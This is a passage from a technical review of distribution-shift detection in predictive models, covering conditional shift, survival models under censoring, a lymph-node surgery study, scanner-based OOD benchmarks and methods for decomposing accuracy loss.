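The second term is low if the prediction is unusual for similar inputs in the training data. In tests on simulated waves, low densities were associated with large errors for four different network designs. But the prediction f(x) depends only on x, so the score does too, and it can't detect a pure conditional shift. The wave tests couldn't show this weakness because the same physical equation determined the outcomes in training and testing.

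*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) includes real conditional shifts. It tests 12 methods that give 95% prediction intervals, using seven engineering datasets. In five, the hardest test used inputs outside the training range, such as concrete older than any in the training data. In the other two, the inputs overlapped with the training inputs, but their relation to the outcome changed. One of these involved jet engines with a new type of fault. The other involved an air-quality sensor calibrated before December and used through the winter, when at most 1.6% of cases fell outside the training range on any single input.

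In ordinary conditions, the conformal methods' intervals contained the true outcome at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. In the hardest tests, the 11 methods that always gave an interval averaged between 40% and 75%. The remaining method weights held-out cases by their similarity to the new inputs and gives no interval if too few are similar. It gave none 98% of the time on the five datasets with inputs outside the range and 85% of the time over all seven, which implies only about half the time on the two with conditional shift. Lawal and colleagues note that weighting by inputs can't correct a change in P(Y|X). They also found that tuning the methods on training data did not indicate which ones would improve in the hardest tests.

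### An experiment that would test functional detection

A direct test would vary the inputs and P(Y|X) separately, and record both flags and errors. In Friedman's formula, replacing the term 10X₄ with 10(1 − X₄) changes P(Y|X). Because X₄ is uniform, the overall distribution of outcomes stays the same if the input distribution stays the same, so a hospital that tracked only its average outcome would miss the change. The original and modified formulas can each be combined with four sets of inputs.

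For a model that has learned the original formula perfectly within the training range and stays flat beyond it, the typical error (the root mean square) would be:

| Inputs | Original formula | Reversed X₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Noise variable X₁₀ moved up by 2 standard deviations | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| X₄ restricted to the upper half of its range | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| X₄ moved up by 2 standard deviations | 2.7 | 10.7 |

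With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, an ideal functional detector would flag about 5% of cases where the original formula holds and the error is 1.0, and most cases where the formula has changed. No input-based detector can do this, because it must flag cases at the same rate in both columns of a row. The experiment would still show how close each input-based detector comes to the best performance possible from inputs alone.

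The second row would test the claim that Lu and Ishwaran's benchmarks don't test. Euclidean distance on all ten standardized inputs would flag about 40% of these cases under the original formula, although the predictions are just as accurate as before. outPro should flag only about 5% if VarPro leaves out X₁₀. The researcher could make this test harder by adding hundreds of noise variables, correlating X₁₀ with X₄, or using only 60 training cases, so that VarPro sometimes selects the wrong variables.

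The last row would show whether flagged cases have larger errors when the formula hasn't changed. About 42% of these cases remain within the training range and have a typical error of 1.0, compared with about 3.5 for the rest. A useful detector should give higher scores to the second group. The researcher should therefore report the average error of flagged and unflagged cases along with AUROC, and include a range check and an importance-weighted distance as baselines. The engine and air-quality datasets would then allow a test on real conditional shifts, since both include the outcomes needed to measure error.

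## What changes when the outcome is a survival time?

A survival model estimates the probability of living past each time t and is trained partly on patients who were still alive when their records ended. This complicates shift detection because every patient's risk can change without altering the order in which a model ranks them, and a change in record-keeping can look like a change in risk.

### Four kinds of change

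Many survival models assume proportional hazards:

h(t|x) = h₀(t) exp(β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d).

The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the hazard at time t for a patient whose inputs are all zero. Each coefficient β_j determines the factor by which input j multiplies the hazard, and this factor is the same at every time. The cumulative hazard H(t|x) is the integral of the hazard from 0 to t, and the survival function is S(t|x) = exp(−H(t|x)).

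The mix of inputs, the baseline hazard, the coefficients and the censoring can each change between training and use. Suppose Ann has an 80% chance of surviving five years. Ben has a longer tumor, which gives him twice Ann's hazard, so his chance is 0.8², or 64%.

| What changes | Ann's five-year survival | Ben's five-year survival | Chance that Ben dies first | Conditional shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
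| More patients like Ben arrive | 80% | 64% | 67% | No |
| The baseline hazard doubles | 64% | 41% | 67% | Yes |
| A new drug cuts the hazard of long tumors to a quarter | 80% | 89% | 33% | Yes |
| Follow-up gets shorter | 80% | 64% | 67% | No |

Doubling every hazard squares every survival probability, so the model's estimates become 16 points too high for Ann and 23 points too high for Ben. But Ben's hazard is still twice Ann's. Under proportional hazards, the chance that he dies first is his share of their combined hazard, 2/3, so the model ranks them as well as before. In a real sample the C-index might change slightly, because more deaths make more pairs comparable, but it doesn't measure how wrong the probabilities are. The new drug reverses the ranking. outPro can't detect either change, because the inputs stay the same.

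The C-index can also fall without any conditional shift. A correct model ranks two patients correctly 80% of the time if their hazards differ by a factor of 4, but only 60% of the time if they differ by a factor of 1.5. A correct model will therefore have a lower C-index at a clinic whose patients all have similar risks.

### When only the follow-up changes

A hospital that follows patients like Ann for five years records deaths for 20% of them. If it follows them for only two years, and their hazard is constant, it records deaths for 8.5%, even though their risk is the same. Standard survival methods correct for the shorter follow-up as long as censoring is unrelated to survival among patients with the same inputs.

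They fail when that condition doesn't hold. Suppose half of a group of similar-looking patients are frail and have a 40% chance of surviving five years, while the rest have an 80% chance, so true survival is 60%. If the frail patients start moving to hospices right after surgery and the hospital loses track of them, its records will show 80% survival. From the records alone, the hospital couldn't tell this apart from the effect of a better treatment.

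Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious problem in *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs*. Suppose a dataset of scans ends in 2026 and the task is to predict death within five years. Patients scanned in 2018 include both deaths and confirmed five-year survivors, but no one scanned in 2024 can be a confirmed five-year survivor yet. If AUROC is computed by comparing patients who died with confirmed survivors, recent patients appear only among the deaths. A model can then look accurate by recognizing newer scanners and rating their patients as high-risk.

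Xu and colleagues simulated 10,000 records with 128 inputs, 32 of which carried information about the date. In the first two scenarios below, no input had anything to do with survival. The figures are for a classifier with a separate output for each time horizon:

| Scenario | Five-year AUROC | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| All records end on the same date | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Recent survivors also have less documented follow-up | 0.82 | 0.61 |
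| Risk really does rise over the years | 0.82 | 0.60 |

The second scenario is common because a hospital hears about a death when it happens but confirms survival only at the next visit. The results in this scenario are nearly identical to those of a real rise in risk, so an analyst couldn't tell the two apart using these measures.

Weighting the observed cases to make up for the censored ones hardly helped. For a second model, it lowered the AUROC in the second scenario only from 0.81 to 0.78, because there were no recent five-year survivors to weight more heavily. Extending the follow-up until every patient had at least five years lowered the AUROC to 0.51. When risk actually rose, the AUROC after the same extension was still 0.58, so longer follow-up can help distinguish the two explanations.

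The same thing happened with 25,511 real mammograms taken from 2013 to 2020. When the cancer records also ended in 2020, the date of the exam alone predicted cancer within five years with an AUROC of 0.96, and a network trained on the images reached 0.86. After Xu and colleagues extended the records to 2025, the date's AUROC fell to 0.55 and a retrained network's to 0.68. The women and their images were the same both times, although the drop from 0.86 to 0.68 could be mistaken for a conditional shift if seen on its own.

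Xu and colleagues also propose a warning sign. They take pairs of patients with the same event status and similar follow-up times, and measure the share of pairs in which the model gives the more recent patient a higher risk. If date has no effect, the share should be about 50%. It was 58% for the first mammogram network at five years and 49% for the retrained one. But in the simulations, the classifier's share was 88% both when all records ended on the same date and when risk really rose. A high share therefore shows that predicted risk rises with date, but not why.

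This problem can also affect a detector that takes its variables from the fitted model. If the model has learned to treat scanner features as signs of risk, the detector will give them weight and may raise an alarm at every scanner upgrade.

Censoring also limits which shifts the data can define. If no training patient was followed for more than five years, the training data don't determine ten-year survival for any x, just as they don't determine outcomes for inputs outside the support. *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift* (2025) links instability at long survival times to this lack of information. It also adjusts prediction intervals for covariate shift by weighting past patients who resemble the new ones more heavily. In simulations, this brought the share of intervals that contained the true survival time much closer to the intended level.

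The paper then applies the method to two breast cancer datasets, Rotterdam and GBSG, in which 37% and 56% of patients are censored, respectively. The difference between these rates doesn't show which group lives longer, because it could come from different lengths of follow-up. The method's weights can't correct for conditional shift because they are based only on inputs.

Little other research covers how survival models perform under shift. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), which deals with changes in how clinicians observe their patients, found only one earlier study of how well survival models transfer to new settings. In that study, methods meant to reduce the effects of shift brought limited gains.

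### How VarPro handles censored outcomes

VarPro normally averages recorded outcomes, but when survival times are censored, some outcomes are missing. For a patient last seen alive at two years, nobody knows whether the five-year outcome is 0 or 1.

One solution is to give each observed death at time T a weight of 1/G(T), where G(T) is the probability that a patient is still under observation at T. If that probability is 5%, each death counts as 20 deaths. Lu and Ishwaran reject this approach because G has to be estimated and the weights can get very large.

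They use an external estimate instead. They fit a survival model, usually a random survival forest, to all the training data and then replace each patient's outcome with the model's estimate for that patient. VarPro averages these estimates over each rule's box and release region as usual.

A convenient quantity to estimate is the restricted mean survival time, the average time a patient lives within a fixed period τ:

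∫₀^τ S(t|x) dt = E[min(T, τ) | X = x].

With τ = 5 years and a constant hazard, Ann's restricted mean survival time is 4.5 years, and it falls to 4.0 years if her hazard doubles. If the forest's estimates average 4.0 years in a rule's box and 3.6 years after VarPro removes the rule's condition on tumor length, the 0.4-year difference counts toward the importance of tumor length.

Lu and Ishwaran prove that their earlier results still hold if the external estimate converges to the truth uniformly, meaning that its largest error shrinks to zero. This is a strong condition, although it only has to hold over a suitable part of the input space. Using an external estimate also makes VarPro depend on a model. VarPro still avoids artificial patients, but if the forest treats a noise variable as signal, VarPro may do the same.

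Lu and Ishwaran tested VarPro on simulated data with 200 patients and 500 to 1,500 variables, ten of which were signal. When half of the survival times were censored, 53% to 57% of the variables VarPro selected were signal. When 75% were censored, the share fell to 42% or 43%, so most were noise. VarPro did best overall among the four methods, but with 1,500 variables and 75% censoring, a method based on how early trees split on each variable had a higher share of signal variables, 52%.

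In a study of 23,701 patients who took an exercise test, Lu and Ishwaran set τ to three years. VarPro ranked sex among its top five variables, while gradient boosting did not rank it in the top twelve. Overall survival was similar for men and women, but poor exercise capacity lowered men's survival more. A detector built on VarPro would therefore include sex, which a method that measures only average effects could miss.

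The restricted mean can also hide differences within the chosen period. If 20% of a group die immediately and the rest live past five years, the group's five-year restricted mean is 4.0 years. Ann's is nearly the same after her hazard doubles, but her chance of surviving five years is 64%, compared with 80% for the group.

### The esophageal cancer study

Lu and Ishwaran avoided censoring in their gene-expression benchmark by turning survival into a regression outcome, but they applied outPro directly to survival times in a study of esophageal cancer. The data come from an international registry of patients treated only with esophagectomy, the surgical removal of the esophagus. Lu and Ishwaran analyzed 6,142 patients with adenocarcinoma, one of the two main types of the disease, using 35 variables, including tumor depth, tumor length and age.

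For survival times, outPro uses a random survival forest, in which each terminal node estimates a survival curve from the training patients in it. The nodes still define boxes, so outPro can find neighbors and measure distances as usual. Each patient gets one score, which doesn't vary with the time horizon.

The question was how many lymph nodes a surgeon should remove. Surgeons take out nearby nodes during the operation, and a pathologist checks which ones are positive, meaning they contain cancer. Lu and Ishwaran focused on tumors that had grown deep into or through the wall of the esophagus (stages pT3 and pT4). For each cut-off from 0 to 30, they set aside the patients who had a deep tumor, at least one positive node, and at least that many nodes removed. Everyone else served as training data. This gave 31 hold-out scenarios, and in each they computed the average OOD score of the held-out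 patients, expressed as a percentile of the training scores.

The average score fell as the cut-off rose. It dropped below the 95th percentile at a cut-off of about 3 for patients with one to six positive nodes, but only at about 30 for patients with seven or more. Surgeons don't know during the operation how many nodes are positive, so Lu and Ishwaran suggest removing about 30 nodes when a tumor seems deeply invasive. They note that earlier work on the same registry had found optimum numbers between 29 and 50.

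### Does a low score support removing more nodes?

A low OOD score means that a patient resembles the training patients in the variables outPro uses. It doesn't mean that the patient lived longer. The scores in this study would probably fall even if removing nodes had no effect, because the training data change with the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Patients with deep tumors and positive nodes in the training data |
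|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 7 | Those with at most 6 nodes removed, so none with 7 or more positive nodes |
| 30 | Those with at most 29 nodes removed |

At a cut-off of 0, the training data contain nobody with the same combination of deep tumor and positive nodes, so the scores are high. As the cut-off rises, similar patients enter the training data and the scores fall. Lu and Ishwaran note that patients with seven or more positive nodes must have had at least seven removed, which affects where their curve can drop. But they also attribute the decline to the remaining patients having more similar survival, which the score doesn't measure.

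The point where the curve crosses the threshold may therefore depend on the size of the registry. Suppose the registry has 300 patients with deep tumors and at least seven positive nodes, ten for each number of removed nodes from 7 to 36. If the score falls below the threshold once 50 of these patients are in the training data, the curve crosses at a cut-off of 12. With half as many patients, it crosses at 17. The recommendation would differ by five nodes even though the surgery and its results were the same.

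Low scores for patients who had more extensive surgery would also be little reason to prefer the larger operation. At a cut-off of 30, every training patient with a deep tumor and positive nodes had fewer than 30 nodes removed, so a low score would mean that a patient looks like those who had less surgery. The scores would not reveal harm either, because VarPro measures importance by absolute differences. If removing more nodes shortened life by as much as it now seems to lengthen it, the number of nodes removed would have about the same importance.

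Finally, the figure of 30 comes only from patients with seven or more positive nodes. According to Lu and Ishwaran's forest, these patients gain the least from having more nodes removed.

### Selection and stage migration

The forest provides separate evidence, since its predicted five-year survival generally rises with the number of nodes removed. This association could have several causes other than the operation. *Lymph Node Yield and Disease-Free Survival After Neoadjuvant Chemoimmunotherapy* describes the node count as a stand-in for surgical technique, the pathologist's work and the quality of the hospital. *Patterns of Lymph Node Metastases After Multimodality Therapy in Esophageal Carcinoma* adds that some tumors provoke a stronger immune response, which may produce more nodes to count and also improve survival.

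Another explanation is stage migration. A surgeon who removes more nodes finds more positive ones, which moves some patients into a more advanced stage. Suppose a patient has 30 nodes, three of them positive, and the surgeon removes a random selection. With 10 nodes removed, the chance of missing all three is

(20 × 19 × 18) / (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 28%.

With 20 removed, it is 3%. Now take 200 patients. One hundred have no positive nodes and 70% of them survive five years. Sixty have a few positive nodes and 50% survive, and forty have many and 20% survive. A limited operation misses the positive nodes in half of the sixty:

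| Operation | Survival, labeled node-negative | Survival, labeled node-positive | Survival, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 65% | 33% | 54% |
| Extensive | 70% | 38% | 54% |

Survival improves by about five points in both groups even though nobody lives longer. This happens because the patients who change groups do worse than those who stay node-negative but better than those who were already node-positive.

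Grouping patients by the number of positive nodes, as Lu and Ishwaran do, doesn't solve this. A patient with two positive nodes out of four removed probably has more cancer left behind than one with two out of forty, but both belong to the same group.

The number of nodes removed does affect staging in real data. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of lymph node examined count on accurate staging and survival*, studied 7,356 patients from a US cancer registry. In adenocarcinoma, each additional node examined raised the odds of finding a positive one by 2.3%, so 20 more nodes would raise them by about 58%. *Optimization strategies for ultrasound zoning of cervical lymph nodes in esophageal cancer* cites Japanese data from 1991 in which surgeons found positive nodes in 58.7% of patients when they removed nodes from only the chest and abdomen, and in 72.9% when they also removed nodes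 from the neck.

Xia and colleagues also found that each additional node examined was associated with a 1.2% lower hazard among node-positive patients with adenocarcinoma. But for node-positive patients with the deepest tumors (T4), the hazard ratio was 1.000, which means no association. They recommend examining at least 15 nodes in adenocarcinoma, half of Lu and Ishwaran's figure. Xia and colleagues say it is unresolved whether removing more nodes improves survival or only improves staging, but they later write that it improves survival.

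Other studies conflict on whether removing more lymph nodes improves survival. Schuring, van Berge Henegouwen and Gisbertz (2023), in *History and evidence for state of the art of lymphadenectomy*, review a study of 2,303 patients that found the best number to remove was 23 or more, and another of 606 patients that found no benefit from removing more. Among other weaknesses in the second study, patients with more nodes removed had more advanced tumors, which could have hidden a benefit. Khoma, Paredes and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive lymphadenectomy may improve survival in node negative oesophageal cancer*, used the records of a single surgeon. This removes differences between surgeons but not stage migration, because a patient with few nodes examined may be classed as node-negative when the cancer has spread to nodes that weren't examined.

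A randomized trial avoids these problems if it compares everyone assigned to each operation, regardless of the stage the pathologist finds. Schuring and colleagues describe one with 400 patients who had squamous-cell carcinoma, the other main type of esophageal cancer. The larger operation removed a median of 37 nodes, compared with 24 for the smaller one, and led pathologists to assign higher stages. The trial's long-term survival results were not yet available when the review appeared.

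Treatment has also changed. The registry patients had surgery alone, while Schuring and colleagues describe chemotherapy or chemoradiotherapy before surgery as the current standard. A patient today can match a registry patient on all 35 variables and still have different survival prospects. outPro can't detect this conditional shift, which affects any advice drawn from the registry. *German guidelines for the diagnosis and treatment of squamous-cell carcinoma and adenocarcinoma* reports that surgeons who clear lymph nodes from the chest and abdomen remove a median of 27, so the advice is close to existing practice.

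### Scanner settings and cancer survival

*CURE-OOD* tests detectors on 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer who had CT scans between 2005 and 2017. It divides them by four scanner settings: pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness and X-ray tube current. For example, models trained on scans with 2 mm slices are then given scans with 2.5 mm slices. The four endpoints are overall survival and survival without local, regional or distant recurrence. Each of the 16 combinations of setting and endpoint has its own model.

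The C-index was lower on the OOD scans for all 16 models. The drop averaged 0.09 and ranged from 0.001, for overall survival with a change in slice thickness, to 0.299, for distant recurrence with a change in exposure time.

The individual losses are imprecise because each test set has only 100 patients. Only 134 of the 2,366 patients had a regional recurrence, so a typical test set has about six. A C-index based on six events has a standard error of roughly 0.1, which is as large as many of the losses. All 16 losses go in the same direction, which is better evidence, although they aren't independent because the models share many patients.

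*CURE-OOD* treats these changes as covariate shifts. But hospitals replace scanners over time, and treatments and follow-up can change over the same years. Since the benchmark divides patients only by scanner setting, some of the lost accuracy may come from conditional shift or from censoring.

Several detectors made for classification did worse than chance. The energy score, for example, had an average AUROC of 0.41 for overall survival. It rates inputs with larger outputs as more familiar, because in classification a large output usually means strong evidence for a class. The survival models in *CURE-OOD* instead produce one output for each of eight time intervals. Most patients survive the early intervals, so training pushes those outputs far below zero. On unfamiliar scans the outputs rise toward zero, so the energy score wrongly rates those scans as more familiar.

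Reversing the energy score would give an average AUROC of 0.59, but a hospital would need to know in advance that the score was reliably backwards.

*CURE-OOD* proposes a score called HazardDev, which compares a patient's predicted hazard in each interval, h(tᵢ|x), with the average over the training patients, h̄(tᵢ):

HazardDev(x) = Σᵢ ( h(tᵢ|x) − h̄(tᵢ) ).

For overall survival, its average AUROC was 0.587, the highest of the ten methods and almost exactly what the reversed energy score would give. For the other endpoints, it was between 0.56 and 0.59. These values are too low for most practical uses.

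HazardDev also doesn't measure deviation in the usual sense, because it adds up signed differences. The training average is the same for everyone, so the score simply ranks patients by their total predicted hazard. Suppose the average hazard is 0.10 in each of the eight intervals:

| Patient | Predicted hazard | HazardDev | Sum of absolute differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patient with advanced cancer | 0.20 in every interval | 0.80 | 0.80 |
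| OOD patient with low predicted risk | 0.02 in every interval | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| OOD patient with only early risk | 0.20 in the first four intervals, 0 in the rest | 0 | 0.80 |

HazardDev flags the ordinary patient and misses both OOD patients. Absolute differences would catch both OOD patients but would still wrongly flag the ordinary one, since a high predicted risk can be correct. HazardDev worked as well as it did because unfamiliar scans happened to raise the predicted hazard in these models.

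A detector would still be useful if it were better at catching the most damaging shifts. *CURE-OOD* compares HazardDev's detection performance with the loss in C-index across the 16 combinations. The Pearson correlation was 0.258, and the Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, was 0.050. For example, a change in exposure time was about equally detectable for overall survival (AUROC 0.62) and distant recurrence (0.65), but the C-index fell by 0.04 and 0.30 respectively. With only 16 points, a 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation runs from about −0.27 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one.

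## What can be detected once outcomes arrive?

Once a hospital knows what happened to its new patients, it can test for conditional shift by comparing their outcomes with those of similar earlier patients. The comparison works only where the old and new inputs overlap.

### Testing for a change in outcomes

A difference in overall outcome rates isn't enough to show conditional shift, because covariate shift changes them too. Suppose both the age mix and the risk of older patients change:

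| Age group | Share of patients, old | Share of patients, new | Readmission rate, old | Readmission rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 80% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 20% | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 14% | 31% |

A conditional two-sample test first corrects for the change in inputs, then compares outcomes:

1. Estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. The ratio is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for younger patients and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for older ones. With many inputs, the analyst can train a classifier to guess whether a case is old or new. If there are equally many of each, the ratio is the classifier's odds that the case is new.
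2. Weight each old case by its ratio. The old readmission rate becomes 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30% = 24%.
3. Compare this with the new rate of 31%. The age mix explains 10 points of the 17-point rise, and the other 7 points come from the change in P(Y|X).
4. Check whether chance could explain the difference. With 1,000 old and 500 new patients, the standard error is about 3 points, so a difference of 7 points has a p-value of about 0.02.

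The weighted rate depends heavily on the 200 older patients in the old data. With only 20 of them, the standard error would be over 7 points and the test would probably miss the change.

Comparing averages can also miss changes that cancel out, as in the earlier example where readmission became rarer among younger patients and more common among older ones. The analyst should therefore compare residuals (outcomes minus predictions) within groups of similar patients. In that example, the residuals average −5 points for younger patients and +20 for older ones.

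Residuals also make the test less sensitive to bad weights. If the classifier misses part of the change in inputs, the remaining covariate shift can look like conditional shift in a comparison of outcomes. A correct model's residuals average zero for every kind of patient, so their overall average stays at zero whatever the weights. For numerical outcomes, average residuals don't show changes in spread, so the analyst has to compare whole distributions.

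### One framework for five kinds of shift

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, test separately for changes in P(X,Y), P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X). They measure each change by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over new cases of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The divergences also add up:

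KL(X,Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X).

In the example above, the change in age mix has a KL(X) of 0.583, and the conditional shift has a much smaller KL(Y|X) of 0.016. But the conditional shift makes the model's risk estimate 10 points too low for 70% of new patients, while the change in age mix doesn't make any estimate wrong. The size of a divergence can therefore be a poor guide to the harm a shift causes.

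To estimate these quantities, Maia Polo and colleagues pool the old and new cases and split them into a training set and a test set. They train one classifier to separate old from new cases using inputs and outcomes, and another using inputs alone. Each classifier gives an estimated probability ratio. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the new test cases gives an estimate of KL(X,Y) for the first classifier and KL(X) for the second. Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives an estimate of KL(Y|X).

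The estimate will rarely be zero even without a conditional shift, so they need to know how large it can get by chance. They could find out by shuffling the "old" and "new" labels among cases with the same inputs if the only input were age group, but most combinations of detailed inputs occur only once. They therefore estimate a single P(Y|X) from the pooled training cases, replace each new test outcome with a random draw from it, and recompute the statistic. If 3 of 199 such simulations give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.02.

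Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus the error in the estimated P(Y|X), measured as the expected total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions of all the new test outcomes together. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. It grows here with the number of cases. If the true readmission rate is 31% for every patient and the estimate is 30%, the distance is about 0.09 for 100 patients and 0.27 for 1,000. With 1,000 patients, the guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test is therefore about 32%. The actual rate may be lower, but with enough outcomes even a small modeling error can cause a false alarm.

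### Dividing up a loss of accuracy

A hospital may care less about whether P(Y|X) has changed than about how much the change has hurt its model. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method called DISDE that divides a rise in average error into three terms. Let P be the old population and Q the new one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average error at inputs x in each. S is a shared distribution of inputs that occur in both. The rise in error is

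(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]),

where the subscript on each E gives the distribution of inputs used for the average. The first and third terms measure the effect of changed inputs, moving from P to S and then from S to Q. The middle term holds the inputs fixed and changes only P(Y|X).

For the shared distribution, Cai and colleagues choose a density proportional to

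p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the old and new input densities. It is high only where both are high.

Suppose a model predicts that nobody will be readmitted, so its error rate equals the readmission rate, and the new population includes patients over 80:

| Age group | Old share | New share | Shared distribution | Old error | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 80% | 30% | 60.4% | 10% | 10% |
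| 60 to 79 | 20% | 50% | 39.6% | 30% | 40% |
| 80 and over | 0% | 20% | 0% | None | 50% |

The average error rises from 14% to 33%:

| Step | Average error before | Average error after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old inputs to shared inputs, old P(Y\|X) | 14.0% | 17.9% | 3.9 points |
| Old P(Y\|X) to new P(Y\|X), shared inputs | 17.9% | 21.9% | 4.0 points |
| Shared inputs to new inputs, new P(Y\|X) | 21.9% | 33.0% | 11.1 points |

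Without overlap, the middle term is undefined. R_P(x) averages over old outcomes at x, and there are none for patients over 80. Their 50% error therefore goes into the third term, and the data can't show whether their risk was always high or became high only recently. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), which divides up a performance gap in another way, also assumes overlapping inputs and suggests restricting the comparison to the common support when they don't overlap fully.

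The middle term is an average over the shared distribution, not over all new patients. If the analyst averaged over the new patients under 80 instead, the term would be 6.3 points. The exact number depends on the choice of shared distribution, but Cai and colleagues found that other reasonable choices changed their conclusions little.

In practice, the analyst trains a classifier to separate old from new inputs. If there are equally many of each, the analyst weights each old case by its estimated probability of being new, and each new case by its estimated probability of being old. The cases hardest to classify therefore count the most. Cai and colleagues also prove that bootstrapping (repeating the calculation on resampled data) gives valid confidence intervals, provided the classifier's probability estimates meet certain accuracy conditions.

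The researchers tested DISDE on US census data. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland, and DISDE attributed much of the drop in accuracy to conditional shift. A new West Virginia model that included education was 70% accurate in Maryland. They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. DISDE attributed most of that drop to the third term, correctly reflecting the lack of older people in the training data.

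But DISDE measures changes in error, and P(Y|X) can change without raising the error. In the earlier hospital example, the age mix stayed the same while the readmission rate fell from 10% to 5% for younger patients and rose from 30% to 50% for older patients. A model that predicts no readmissions has an error rate of 14% both before and after, so all three terms are zero. Squared error can even fall. For a model that still gives younger patients a 10% risk and older patients a 30% risk, the average squared error drops from 0.114 to 0.098, because outcomes have become easier to predict for most patients. DISDE would show an improvement although every risk estimate is now wrong. A hospital that uses the probabilities should also check residuals.

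### Finding where the change is largest

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, use the same weights to find the regions where P(Y|X) changed most. They fit one model to the old outcomes and another to the new ones, weighting both sets of cases to resemble the shared distribution. They then fit a shallow decision tree to predict the absolute difference between the two models' predictions. Each leaf of the tree is a region with a simple description, such as "over 65 with a tumor longer than 6 cm", and conditional shift is most likely in the regions with the largest differences.

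They tried this on a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. They trained it on 20,000 people in California and applied it in Puerto Rico, where they had 4,000 labeled cases. The largest differences were among college graduates in jobs such as management, business and education.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe two remedies in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, another version of the same study. Adding 250 labeled cases from the affected region improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 random cases from the whole territory. They also suspected that language explained part of the shift, and adding English proficiency as an input greatly reduced the loss attributed to conditional shift. The same input didn't noticeably help in South Dakota, so an explanation for one new population may not apply to another.

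The absolute difference can hide the direction of a change. The fixed-dose drug in the earlier example raised survival by 20 points in taller patients and lowered it by 20 in shorter ones. The absolute difference is the same for everyone, so the tree would not split on height and would produce one large region. A tree fitted to the signed difference would separate the patients the drug helps from those it harms.

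The method also has no built-in test of whether a region's change is real. Suppose a tree has 20 regions with 50 new patients in each, and the true readmission rate is still 30% in every region. Each region's observed rate has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the largest apparent change will typically be about 14 points. An analyst should therefore find the regions with one set of outcomes and test them with another.

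This kind of search comes closest to measuring what Lu and Ishwaran call "regions of the feature space that the model relies upon." It finds where P(Y|X) has changed, and the analyst can multiply each change by the share of new patients affected. A 20-point change that affects 5% of patients moves the average risk by 1 point, while a 5-point change that affects 60% moves it by 3. This is one way to measure reliance, but a hospital might reasonably give more weight to the smaller group if those patients are at risk of a serious mistake.

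### How common is conditional shift in tabular data?

Liu and colleagues used DISDE to compare populations in census and traffic data. The last column of the table shows how well a model's accuracy in the old population predicted its accuracy in the new one, across many kinds of model and settings.

| Task | Change of population | Loss of accuracy | Share of loss from conditional shift | R² between old and new accuracy |
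|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trip time | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
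| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers chose these examples to cover a range of shifts, and created the last one by resampling people by age. Where conditional shift dominated, accuracy on the old population was a poor guide to which model would do best on the new one, so outcomes from the new population would also help in choosing a model.

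Their overall figures are harder to interpret. They write that accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of populations, and that conditional shift explained over half of the loss in 87.2% of these. Elsewhere they say that 80% of pairs had mainly conditional shift, and that 169 is the number of all possible pairs in their seven settings. This second description of the 169 pairs seems more likely, because the loss in the New York example was only 6.4 points. Either way, conditional shift was the main cause in most pairs. In a revised version from August 2025, Wang and colleagues extended the analysis to eight datasets and 172 pairs, and again found that conditional shift was the most common type.

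A larger study by Zeng and colleagues covers 7,650 geographic shifts. For each of three census tasks (income, moving home and public health insurance), they trained models on each of 51 US states and territories and applied them to the other 50. Using DISDE, they attributed the performance losses mainly to conditional shift, but they give no overall percentage.

The 7,650 pairs are not independent evidence, because each place appears in 100 pairs per task and all the data come from one survey in one country. The result also depends on which inputs the researchers included. The income task has only nine, and adding English proficiency turned part of a conditional shift into a covariate shift. The studies therefore show that conditional shift is common when a model with few inputs is trained in one place and used in another, but they provide much less evidence about a hospital that records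 hundreds of measurements.

TableShift, a benchmark of fifteen tasks by Gardner and colleagues, seems to show the opposite. Across 19 kinds of model, accuracy loss correlated at about 0.7 with the change in the share of positive outcomes, but had no clear relationship with the benchmark's measure of conditional shift. Gardner and colleagues suggest that covariate shift may explain most of the remaining loss.

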